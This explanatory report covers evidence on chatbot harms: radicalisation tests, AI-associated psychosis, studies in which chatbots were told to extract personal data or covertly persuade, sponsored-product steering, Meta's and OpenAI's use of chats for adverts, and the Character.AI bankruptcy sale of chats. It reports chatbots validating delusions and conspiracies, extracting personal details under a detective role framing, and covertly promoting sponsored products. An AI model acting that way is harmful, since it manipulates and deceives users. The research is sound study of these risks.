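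The systems differed widely. Arya, a chatbot from the social network Gab, gave high-risk replies to 162 of 180 prompts. Mainstream systems did so about once in 30 replies, and more than half of their replies challenged or redirected the user. Companion chatbots were riskier than general-purpose ones because they more often offered uncritical or emotional validation. Claude was the only system that consistently calmed conversations while recognising signs of radicalisation.

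Dukić and colleagues conclude that a system's design matters more than what the user types. Their results support this, since risk scores stayed broadly stable as the prompts became more extreme. However, the average score for mainstream systems rose from 1.6 to 2.1 on a five-point scale during conversations. High-risk replies more often endorsed a conspiracy theory than called for violence, so a filter that detects only incitement would miss many of them.

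The tests show that a chatbot does not have to endorse a hateful belief just because its user holds it, but researchers wrote the prompts, so the tests cannot show whether a chatbot radicalised anyone. Arya's results also suggest a cause other than engagement metrics, since a developer can build a chatbot to express its users' political views.

### How many people are affected

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Kirgis and colleagues cite Altman's figure of about 800 million weekly ChatGPT users that month. With that many users, the percentages correspond to roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people,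 with some overlap likely.

Small errors can greatly distort estimates of rare conditions. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,500, or 0.04%, false alarms would make up more than half of the 0.07% of users flagged. The system could also miss people who never mention their symptoms. The figures count people who show signs of illness while using ChatGPT, whatever the cause.

Clinical records cover far fewer people but give more detail about each one. Moore and colleagues cite a 2026 review of psychiatric case notes by Olsen and colleagues, which identified 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. The review could count only cases that clinicians happened to write down, so its figure is little help in estimating the total.

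### Whether the chatbot or the illness came first

People who are becoming psychotic may seek out a chatbot because they are isolated, sleepless and preoccupied with an idea that their friends no longer want to discuss. Their logs would then contain many delusions even if the chatbot had no effect on the illness. Technology has also featured in delusions for at least a century. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them, but the machine was imaginary and could not have caused their illness.

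This explanation is plausible, and no study has ruled it out. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses the term "AI-associated psychosis" because researchers have not established a causal relationship. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) cites evidence that a disproportionate number of cases are first episodes of psychosis. This could be because chatbots are making healthy people ill, but people in a first episode also have no diagnosis, no treatment and a strong need to make sense of strange experiences.

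Courts face the same uncertainty. In November 2025 two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging harms that included addiction, delusions and suicide. OpenAI said it was reviewing the claims and that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support. A transcript in which ChatGPT endorses a delusion would help a plaintiff show what the chatbot said, but not how the person would have fared without it.

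Illness may lead someone to a chatbot, which may then make the illness worse, so the two explanations are compatible. Psychiatrists distinguish a passing odd idea from a clinical delusion partly by conviction and preoccupation. Cheng and colleagues showed that agreement increases conviction, at least about ordinary conflicts, and a chatbot that is available all night allows plenty of time for preoccupation. The evidence that chatbots worsen or prolong delusions is therefore stronger than the evidence that they cause delusions in people who would otherwise have stayed well. Dohnány and colleagues point out that people with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs from little evidence, so the same flattering reply could affect them more than it affected Cheng's participants.

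An experiment that deliberately encouraged delusions would be unethical, but AI companies may already have usable data. In one of OpenAI's A/B tests, people who were already ill should be equally common in both groups, so the company could compare how many users in each group later show signs of psychosis. To detect a rise from 0.07% to 0.08% at conventional thresholds for significance and power, it would need about 7.84 × (0.0007 + 0.0008) / 0.0001² ≈ 1.2 million users per group, which is feasible for a service with hundreds of millions of users. The company would also have to check that the more agreeable version had not just made people more willing to disclose their symptoms, perhaps by inviting some of them to a clinical interview.

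## Experiments on drawing out personal information and persuading with it

As far as anyone knows, no company told the chatbots in those logs to promote the beliefs they reinforced. Other researchers have studied deliberate influence by instructing a chatbot to collect personal information, change people's minds or sell them something, and measuring how well it succeeds. Their results suggest that a friendly manner helps a chatbot learn about people without alarming them, but that personal details do little to make it more persuasive, at least in a single conversation. The factual claims it makes, true or false, seem to matter much more.

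### Chatbots instructed to collect personal data

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025), a study led by King's College London, tested 12 chatbots on 502 people. Each chatbot paired one of three open models, one from Mistral and two from Meta, with one of four sets of instructions. The models refused to collect personal data when the researchers asked outright, but complied when told to act as an investigator or detective building a profile of the user.

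Participants thought they were giving feedback on a chatbot and could talk about anything. Software then counted the personal details in each conversation, using 103 categories. People most often revealed their age, hobbies and country, though some disclosed health conditions or income.

| Chatbot | Instructions | Personal details collected | Confirmed cases of false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Hold a conversation | Almost none | 3 |
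| Direct | Ask openly in every exchange | Most | 16 |
| Helpful | Meet the user's request, then ask | About as many as the direct chatbot | 17 |
| Friendly | Do the same, but also offer empathy, stories about other people and promises of confidentiality | Fewer than the direct and helpful chatbots | 4 |

The last column comes from a sample of people who admitted giving false details. The researchers compared their answers with the recruitment website's records, among other checks, and confirmed 40 cases.

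King's College London's press release *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) contains the widely quoted claim that malicious chatbots can get users to reveal "up to 12.5 times more" information. It does not state the baseline, and the figure does not appear in the paper. The baseline is most likely the ordinary chatbot used as the control. Its users revealed so little that even a modest amount would be a large multiple. For example, a rise from 0.4 details to five would be 12.5-fold. "Up to" suggests that the figure describes the chatbot that drew out the most information, not the average one.

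Some coverage also confused the most effective strategy with the one that collected the most data. The empathetic chatbots extracted the least information of the three kinds that asked for it, but *'Malicious' AI chatbots want to trick people into revealing private information* (Desmarais, 2025) reported that they extracted the most. Zhan and colleagues considered this friendly strategy the best because people gave it more truthful answers and were less suspicious of it.

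The three chatbots that sought personal information asked for it about equally often, so the friendly one did not avoid suspicion by asking less. It responded to what people had written before asking for more, and they rated its questions about as relevant and justified as the ordinary chatbot's. One participant said the conversation "made me feel comfortable enough to share more". The other two chatbots' questions often seemed abrupt or irrelevant, and many users lied to protect themselves. The ordinary chatbot's low count of false details means little, because it rarely asked for anything users might want to lie about.

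In a separate test, the researchers offered 50 people an optional form to fill in before a chat, supposedly to make the chatbot more personal. Only 24% gave any information, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to the helpful or friendly version of the largest model. This comparison probably overstates how good the chatbots were at drawing out information, because participants could skip the form with one click, while answering questions was part of the conversation they had agreed to have.

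The experiment shows what an operator could do with a few lines of instructions, but not that any company does it. Companion apps already offer empathy and validation for other reasons, and they may collect more personal information as a result. The researchers also told every friendly chatbot to ask for personal information, so the study can't separate the effect of warmth from the effect of asking.

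### What knowing the user adds

Personal details would be more valuable to an advertiser or a political campaign if they made a chatbot more persuasive. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that they do. In the study, 900 people took part in short debates against either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received demographic facts about the participant.

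GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive than human debaters in 64.4% of the comparisons that were not ties. The study also expresses this result as an 81.2% increase in the odds of greater agreement, since 64.4 divided by 35.6 is about 1.81.

That comparison changes both the debater and the information, so it can't show what the information contributed. A fairer test compares GPT-4 with and without the information. The paper originally reported a significant difference, but the researchers had made a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) puts the gain in odds at 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. If the two versions competed, the one with the information would win about 60 comparisons in 100, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 49 to 69, so the information may have helped a great deal or not at all.

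*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, had enough participants to measure much smaller effects. In the study, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after.

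People who had a persuasive conversation moved an average of 9.4 points further than people who didn't, so someone who started at 50 would typically end at about 59. The researchers then compared ways of increasing the effect.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personalising the conversation | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
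| Choosing each reply with a reward model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.32 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.50 |

Hackenburg and colleagues tested three kinds of personalisation. In the simplest, the model received the person's initial rating and their written explanation of it. The other two used training data that also included nine demographic and political facts about each participant. No method added more than one point to the persuasive effect.

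Conversation data was more useful for training. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations, measured how far each changed the participant's mind, and trained a reward model to predict that change. At each turn, the reward model selected the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies. Chai had used the same technique to keep people talking. Here, the technique raised a small Llama model's persuasive effect from about six points to nine, roughly level with the much larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models, which were already more persuasive, gained only 0.63 points on average.

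In this study, data on how thousands of strangers had responded helped persuasion more than facts about the person in the conversation did. But the researchers had asked everyone to rate their opinions before and after the conversation. A company with only chats and thumbs-ups would find it harder to train for persuasion, because approval of a reply does not show that it changed the user's mind.

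Conversations with more checkable claims were usually more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. They also tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use information, the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims, since instructing a Llama model to invent evidence made it no more persuasive.

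The newer GPT-4o dates from 27 March 2025, around the time of the version that OpenAI restored after withdrawing April's sycophantic update. It was the most persuasive model in the study, but the results don't establish that flattery was the reason.

### Why the two results differ

The studies conflict less than their headlines suggest, because they made different comparisons. Salvi and colleagues' main result compares a language model with people, while Hackenburg and colleagues compared language models with and without personal data. The corrected debate result for the effect of personal data is so uncertain that the effect could be very small. Hackenburg and colleagues' larger study is much better evidence about the average benefit of personalisation, though only for the kinds of data it used.

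A chatbot also gets information about people from the conversation itself. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, conversations averaged seven turns, so even the version with no profile soon had some information about a participant's views. This would reduce the benefit of having that information in advance. A profile might help more when the chatbot has only one chance to persuade someone. In four studies with 1,788 participants, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that ChatGPT's messages had more influence when they were matched to the recipient's psychological profile.

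The type of information may matter too. Knowing that Ruth is 45 and votes Labour would be little help in persuading her that her neighbour is recording her, but it would be much more useful to know that she has heard a clicking noise every night since he moved in. That detail would be in her chat history but not in a demographic profile.

*Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) uses people's histories to predict what will persuade them. *MERIT* (2026) describes an agent for selling insurance that stores its past conversations with each customer persona, along with how persuadable the persona seems, which kinds of argument have worked and what concessions came up. These systems are better evidence of what developers could build than of how much a real chat history would increase persuasion.

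### Promotion inside replies

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a Kindle book to keep. Some used a search engine, and the others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so readers who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

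| How the service promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without the reader noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

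The detection score is the share of the books a reader identified as promoted that were sponsored. Most readers noticed no promotion, which gave them a score of zero. Even when the chatbot made no effort to hide its aim, only 22.3% of readers reported any bias.

Switching from a search engine to a chatbot made no significant difference by itself, but telling the chatbot to persuade produced a large increase. An advert shown separately from the answer, as OpenAI says its adverts are, is therefore closer to the conditions with weaker effects than to the 61% result. The experiment is evidence of what could happen if a company let advertisers influence the answer.

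The warning and labels did not significantly reduce the effect. Telling the chatbot to be subtle did, but the chatbot's rate was still nearly double the search engine's. Covert promotion thus had a commercial cost, which a company might accept to avoid complaints.

Warnings may work better for political arguments. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people, split into three groups, discussed a policy with a chatbot. Telling people that the chatbot was meant to persuade them made it less persuasive, and about 79% of those who were told this later remembered it. The difference might arise because a reader choosing an unfamiliar novel has less reason to resist a recommendation than someone defending a political opinion has to resist an argument.

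Salvi and colleagues also offered readers a dollar in place of their book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points in each group that had faced active persuasion, but most readers who had kept their books still wanted them. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse than the others on average. People might be less forgiving if a chatbot had steered them towards something expensive or harmful.

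Many models will recommend a worse deal when told to. Wu and colleagues nudged 23 models to promote a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, and most of them recommended it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) builds on that work by testing four short prompts that a user could add. The best one cut sponsored recommendations 47-fold on average across ten open models and eliminated them in two OpenAI models. However, it would help only people who thought to use it, and most of the book buyers did not realize that anyone was steering them.

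### Using facts against conspiracy theories

The same persuasive ability can weaken a harmful belief. In experiments published in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. GPT-4 then argued against their reasons. Participants' belief fell substantially and stayed lower for at least two months. Many psychologists had assumed that evidence could do little to change such beliefs because people held them for emotional or social reasons.

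Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran two further experiments with 2,193 Americans to find out why the method works. In the second, which used GPT-5.2, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 out of 100. It fell by 1.4 points in a control group that discussed an unrelated topic. Among people who had thought their theory more likely true than false, 23.1% came to think it more likely false, compared with 1.5% of the control group.

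In the first experiment, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The usual version reduced belief by 10.9 points. Halving the length of the replies, presenting the conversation as a debate, or telling the model to inform people without trying to persuade them made little difference. When told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, the model relied more on stories and appeals to empathy, and belief fell by only 3.8 points.

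Facts clearly mattered, but the experiment could not rule out a smaller contribution from the chatbot's manner. It had too few participants to detect differences smaller than about six or seven points, which is more than half of the whole effect. Other research suggests that gaining people's trust does not always persuade them. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites trials in which a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality changed trust and empathy during conversations about charity but did not consistently change donations.

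A single message tailored to the person's reasons had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. Every version that argued from evidence could use those reasons, so the study does not show how much the tailoring contributed. Tailoring may matter more here than in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, because two people can believe the same theory on completely different evidence.

Belief fell by about eight points even among people who considered their theory very important to their view of the world. It fell more among people who trusted AI more, but still fell by about 11 points among those with relatively low trust.

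These results are encouraging for chatbots that challenge users, but they may not transfer to someone like Ruth. A model can draw on a large public record about the Moon landings, but it has no independent evidence about her ceiling. The participants were people with unusual opinions, not patients with delusions, and people in a delusional spiral seldom ask for a counterargument.

### One conversation and months of use

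Most of these experiments involved a single conversation, usually with someone paid to take part. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The effect of regular use can't simply be extrapolated from this. Suppose every conversation moves someone 10 points and 40% of that effect remains a month later. One conversation a month would eventually add up to 10 / (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. Daily conversations would add up to more than 300 points, on a scale that stops at 100. Later conversations must therefore have less effect than the first, but a trial of a single conversation can't measure how much less.

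Outside an experiment, people also choose which conversations to have. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many would choose to sit through long, fact-filled political arguments. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night probably enjoys it, and may trust it more than a paid participant would or be more practised at ignoring it.

Another difference is that, in most of these trials, researchers chose a position and told the chatbot to move people towards it. In ordinary use, the belief often comes from the user, and the chatbot only has to agree. The small benefit of personalisation in those trials is therefore weak evidence about how much memory could reinforce a belief the user already holds.

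Ethics limits which topics researchers can test. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of chatbots with hidden incentives, excluded self-harm, explicit threats and other high-stakes topics. Even on harmless topics, a short trial can miss effects that take time to develop. In the British trial, for example, stronger belief in AI consciousness emerged only over a month.

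## Meta's use of AI chats to choose adverts and posts

In the persuasion trials, the chatbot itself tried to influence people. A company can also use chats to choose what a person sees afterwards, without changing the chatbot's replies. Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used conversations with its AI to help choose the adverts and posts that people see on Facebook, Instagram and its other services. Meta announced this use of the data itself, but the effect on users is much less clear.

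### What changed in December 2025

Meta (2025) announced on 1 October that more than a billion people used Meta AI each month and that their text and voice chats with it would become "another signal" for recommendations. Someone who chats about hiking might see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or adverts for boots. Meta compared such a chat to liking a page about hiking. The comparison is fair for hobbies, but people who ask a chatbot about a worry usually want an answer, not more posts on the subject.

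The announcement does not explain how the system works. Recommendation systems typically estimate how likely a person is to watch, click on or reply to each item, then rank the items by those estimates. In such a system, a chat about hiking would raise the estimates for posts about trails and adverts for boots.

Instagram's privacy policy changed on 16 December, when the new practice took effect. Naidu (2025) compared the old and new versions in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, written for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms. The new policy covers messages to Meta's AI, the metadata attached to them, and anything that other people tell the AI about a user. Meta can use the chats to personalise its products and the adverts it places in other companies' apps through its Audience Network. The policy no longer details which information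 Meta uses to choose adverts.

The Keyword's *Meta to use AI interactions to personalize ads* reported that users cannot opt out of having their AI chats used for personalisation. They can adjust the adverts and posts they see, but the only sure way to avoid this use of their chats is not to chat with Meta's AI. WhatsApp is a partial exception. Meta does not use a person's WhatsApp chats with its AI to personalise their other Meta accounts if they have not linked WhatsApp to those accounts through Accounts Center.

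The announcement is about conversations with AI and does not mention private messages between people. End-to-end encryption stops Meta from reading a WhatsApp message between two friends, but Meta can normally read what people send to Meta AI, including a friend's message pasted into the chat.

Meta introduced the change in "most regions" without listing the exceptions. Nutech Digital's *Meta AI Chats & Ads Update* (2025), a company blog post updated in June 2026, names them as the EU, the UK and South Korea. Data-protection law probably explains the European exceptions.

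### Further changes in 2026

In June 2026 Meta announced that it would make more use of the information shops and other businesses send it about what people do on their sites. It already used this information to choose adverts. From July, it would also use it to personalise feeds and AI replies in the United States and a number of other countries, according to Meta's *Better Personalization and Changes to Controls for Your Activity From Other Businesses* (2026). Someone who had bought a tent might see more camping videos.

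Meta also withdrew a setting that let people disconnect this activity from their accounts. Another setting still lets them refuse its use for personalisation, but Android Authority's *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* (2026) pointed out that refusing does not stop Meta from collecting the data.

Meta has taken a different approach with Muse, its new personal assistant. *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026) reports that Muse will not supply the same data for targeted advertising as most of Meta's services do. Meta plans to fund it through subscriptions and a small fee on transactions. By default, Meta can train its models on Muse conversations, but it has promised an option that would prevent even Meta from seeing a user's data. Some of these protections do not apply to people who use Meta AI through Facebook, Instagram or the Meta AI app.

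In November a working group of Japan's communications ministry published what four companies had told it about advertising and AI. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Conversations with Meta AI used for advertising* (2026), a news report, Meta said it uses chats with people aged 18 and over for advertising and shows no adverts inside Meta AI. This leaves open whether teenagers' chats can influence the posts they see. All four companies said they do not automatically delete data when a user refuses its use for adverts. Meta's users can ask for deletion, which may take up to 90 days.

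### Excluding a topic and preventing inference

Meta does not use conversations about seven topics to choose people's adverts: religious views, sexual orientation, political views, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs and trade union membership. This rule covers only adverts, and Meta did not specify in its announcement whether a conversation about depression can influence the posts in someone's feed.

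Even a strict rule about topics would not prevent a system from inferring something sensitive from ordinary chats. Suppose that 5% of users are in serious distress, and that three kinds of question are more common among them than among other users:

- how to get back to sleep at three in the morning: four times as common
- what happens after a missed bill: three times as common
- where to borrow money until payday: three times as common

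The initial odds of distress are 1 to 19. If the clues are independent, a user who asks all three questions has odds of 1 × 4 × 3 × 3 to 19, or 36 to 19, which is a probability of about 65%. Money trouble and poor sleep often go together, so the true probability would probably be lower. But it could still be far above 5%, even though the user never named a health condition.

An advertising system could learn from past clicks that people who ask such questions respond to adverts for expensive loans, without making this calculation or having a category for distress. A filter that removes chats about health would not stop this, because none of the three questions has to count as a health question. To find the problem, an auditor would have to compare the adverts shown to distressed people with those shown to everyone else. That would require knowing who was distressed, which is sensitive information,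 so the auditor would probably need volunteers.

The same process could shape a feed. Suppose that Ruth, who suspects her upstairs neighbour of recording her, asks Meta AI whether a phone can pick up voices through a ceiling. The question does not fall clearly under any of the seven topics. Before she asks it, the feed system estimates that she has a 20% chance of finishing a cookery video and a 5% chance of finishing one about hidden microphones. Her question raises the second estimate to 25%, so the microphone video ranks higher. She watches it and two more like it, and the estimate rises to 40%. By the end of the week, her feed is full of stories about people whose neighbours were spying on them.

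The feed might then show Ruth an advert for a microphone detector. If she buys one and the shop reports the sale to Meta, the purchase could influence Meta AI's later replies under the change announced in June 2026. Each company would have responded to what looked like an interest, and Ruth would have seen her suspicion reflected in a video, an advert and a chatbot's reply.

Ruth might instead scroll past the first video, which would lower the estimate, or her feed might fill with useful advice about soundproofing. The trials of memory and persuasion measured what chatbots wrote and how people responded, so they cannot show how often a feed repeats a worry. Meta could find out by excluding chats from the recommendations of a random group of users, then comparing the posts they saw over the following month with those other users saw.

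### The request to the Federal Trade Commission

On 30 October 2025 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Center for Digital Democracy and 34 other groups asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, to stop the change before it took effect. EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta's AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025) relies partly on an order the FTC obtained against Facebook, now Meta, in 2020. The order requires Meta to assess the privacy risks of each new or modified practice that uses consumer data, record its safeguards and obtain an independent assessment every two years. It also forbids Meta from misrepresenting how far it protects users' privacy.

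The groups argue that using chats for adverts is plainly a new or modified practice. This seems right, and it is the strongest part of their case. But the duty they describe requires Meta to assess risks and document safeguards, so Meta could comply and still use chats for adverts. The groups do not claim to know whether Meta made the assessment, and they ask the FTC to say whether it has reviewed one.

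The groups also accuse Meta of an unfair or deceptive practice, the general test in US consumer-protection law. To support the deception claim, they point out that Meta launched its AI features in September 2023 but first disclosed the use of chats for adverts in October 2025, having earlier mentioned only training. The argument is strongest for people who confided in Meta AI during those two years, if Meta now uses their old chats. It is weaker for new chats because Meta announced the change and notified users weeks in advance, although the groups consider this notice inadequate.

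A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The groups list loss of privacy, discrimination and psychological risk as harms, and warn that feeds optimised for engagement can reinforce unhealthy behaviour in minors. They do not measure how much AI chats add to these harms. Meta could also argue that people can avoid the practice by using another chatbot.

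EPIC and the other groups asked the FTC for a formal investigation, publication of its findings and a suspension in the meantime. They wanted the FTC to require opt-in consent from adults and to ban the use of minors' conversations for profit. They also asked it to resume work on its 2023 proposal to change the order, which it had put on hold. The changes would have barred Meta from making money from minors' data, except for limited security purposes.

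Meta's main defence, which it had already given in the announcement, was that many people expect their interactions to make what they see more relevant, and that users can adjust their adverts and feeds at any time. The change took effect on 16 December as planned, according to Nutech Digital.

### How adverts in ChatGPT differ

OpenAI shows adverts below ChatGPT's replies and, in a test, beside images while they are being generated. To choose an advert, it considers the current conversation, advertisers' bids, each advert's text and landing page, and "context hints" from the advertiser. According to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several messages and runs the auction.

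OpenAI's system also writes the search queries that it matches with adverts. Southern (2026) explains in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* that advertisers cannot see these queries and that OpenAI plans no reports on individual prompts. An advertiser therefore cannot read Ruth's question or check how the system interpreted it.

Advertisers receive total views and clicks, and any messages that a user chooses to send them through an advert. They may also be able to guess what a user was discussing. For example, if a company runs a separate advert for people worried about surveillance, a single click on it suggests that the user was discussing that topic.

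Advertisers also give OpenAI information about users. Cox (2026) found in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* that advertisers can target ChatGPT users by email address, phone number or phone identifier. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026), OpenAI responded that it usually deletes uploaded lists within 24 hours, that advertisers cannot see which people matched, and that a list must match at least 25,000 users before an advertiser can use it to select an audience. The minimum makes it harder to single out one person, but an advertiser could still target people with debts if its list matched at least 25,000 users.

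Advertisers also install OpenAI's code on their own websites. Buchodi (2026), in *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*, tested this code on a phone and found that it can link browsing on those sites to a ChatGPT account. The test shows that OpenAI can receive the data, but it doesn't show how OpenAI uses it. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) describes the code as a tool for measuring and optimising adverts.

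| | Meta AI | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Where chats affect adverts | Facebook, Instagram and other Meta services | Inside ChatGPT |
| Do chats also affect posts? | Yes | ChatGPT has no comparable feed |
| Which chats count | Chats with Meta's AI features | The current chat; past chats and memory if the user's settings allow |
| Sensitive topics | Meta does not use seven topics to show adverts | No adverts near health, mental health, politics or similar topics |
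| Age limit | In Japan, Meta says it uses only adults' chats for adverts | No adverts for accounts identified as under 18 |
| Ways to refuse | No opt-out from the use of chats | The user can turn off personalisation, accept lower limits without adverts, or pay for Plus or Pro |

Meta's rule on sensitive topics restricts which conversations it can use to choose adverts, while OpenAI's restricts where adverts can appear. Neither rule is designed to detect distress that shows only in a pattern of ordinary questions. OpenAI does not name debt among its sensitive topics, and it accepts financial advertisers that meet its criteria. A loan advert could therefore appear below a question from someone worried about an overdue bill.

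OpenAI gives users more control over adverts than Meta does. ChatGPT users can see why an advert appeared, delete the data used for adverts and use temporary chats, which have no adverts. OpenAI still uses the current chat to choose adverts when personalisation is off. The free version without adverts allows fewer messages and may not include image generation.

European users have stronger protection. *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's EU privacy policy requires consent before it uses past chats for adverts. Without consent, adverts can still depend on the current chat, location, time of day and device type. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reported that past chats did not yet influence these adverts in August 2026.

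### The case for advertising

Adverts let people use an expensive service without paying for it. OpenAI argues in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that adverts allow more people to use its tools with fewer limits and can help small businesses find customers. Its cheapest subscription, Go, costs $8 a month in the United States and still carries adverts. Many people could not afford that or would not think it worth paying. For someone planning a holiday, a labelled advert below the answer is a minor inconvenience and may even be useful.

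By the end of August 2026, OpenAI was earning money from adverts at a rate of $1 billion a year, and ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. That is less than a dollar a year per user, although many of them saw no adverts. By 21 October, OpenAI had extended adverts to 89 countries, according to its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, and over 100,000 advertisers had used the system.

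The main objection concerns incentives. Each extra message from a subscriber on a flat rate costs the company money, while each extra message from a free user is another chance to show an advert. OpenAI promises not to optimise for time spent and to put users' trust ahead of revenue, but advertising makes those promises more expensive to keep. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported in March that adverts had not affected the company's measures of trust and that users rarely dismissed them. These results are mildly reassuring, but they would not reveal a problem like Ruth's, because she would probably welcome an advert for a microphone detector.

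Some rivals have ruled out adverts or kept chats out of advert targeting. Anthropic ran a Super Bowl campaign with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude", according to Intelligibberish's *ChatGPT Now Has Ads. Here's What That Actually Means for Your Privacy* (2026). Google and TikTok told the Japanese working group that they do not use chatbot conversations to personalise adverts, though Google shows search adverts in some of its conversational AI. LINE Yahoo, the fourth company, matches adverts to users' prompts and offers no way to refuse, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun.

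Giving up adverts removes one reason to prolong conversations, but others remain. Muse will earn a fee when its users make transactions, so Meta may profit if Muse encourages them to buy. Subscription services, including some companion apps, need people to renew.

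## The sale of Character.AI's chat histories in bankruptcy

A company that runs out of money may sell its conversation data along with the rest of the business. Character Technologies, which runs the companion app Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. By early December it had chosen a buyer that would pay more than $32 million for the app, its AI models and its adult users' chats. The court will consider whether to approve the sale at a hearing on 7 and 8 December.

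### From the filing to the auction

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in the US, which lets a business keep operating while a court supervises what happens to its debts and assets. The company was once worth over $1 billion, according to *Private chats could be part of this AI company's bankruptcy sale* (Bradbury, 2026). By October it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (The News International, 2026). It still had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on the app.

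In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company announced that it wanted to sell or license all or nearly all of its assets. Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology, along with certain legal claims. The offer did not include the app or the chats, so the company looked for a second "stalking horse", a bidder whose offer sets the price others must beat at auction.

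On 14 November, Character.AI chose a bid from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a Delaware company that was one day old. Smirks and Pangs offered $10 million in cash and would take on some of Character.AI's liabilities. It would receive a $350,000 fee if another bidder won. *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the assets on offer included the website and apps, all the AI models, users' account information and chats, advertising data, the brand, nine patents, and the accounts through which Character.AI earned money from other firms' adverts.

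Character.AI asked the court to keep the identity of the bidder's backer confidential, arguing that disclosure could expose the backer's investment strategy. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Judge Brendan Shannon approved Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder on 24 November on condition that the company name the backer. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

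The court had scheduled the auction for 1 December. The next day, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named Smirks and Pangs as the winner and Disney as the buyer of the separate licence. The winning bid includes $24.7 million in cash. If that deal falls through, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the platform. The company expects to complete both sales around 31 December.

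### What the records hold

The states opposing the sale count more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million whose users registered as minors. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) describes chats in which characters drew children and adults into explicit sexual conversations, and others in which users told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. The records link each chat to the user's profile and IP address, and to a risk score if Character.AI had flagged the user.

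The app has many more US accounts than its 12 million monthly users worldwide, so many of the accounts must be dormant. Someone who tried the app for a week and forgot about it may not know that their chats are part of a sale.

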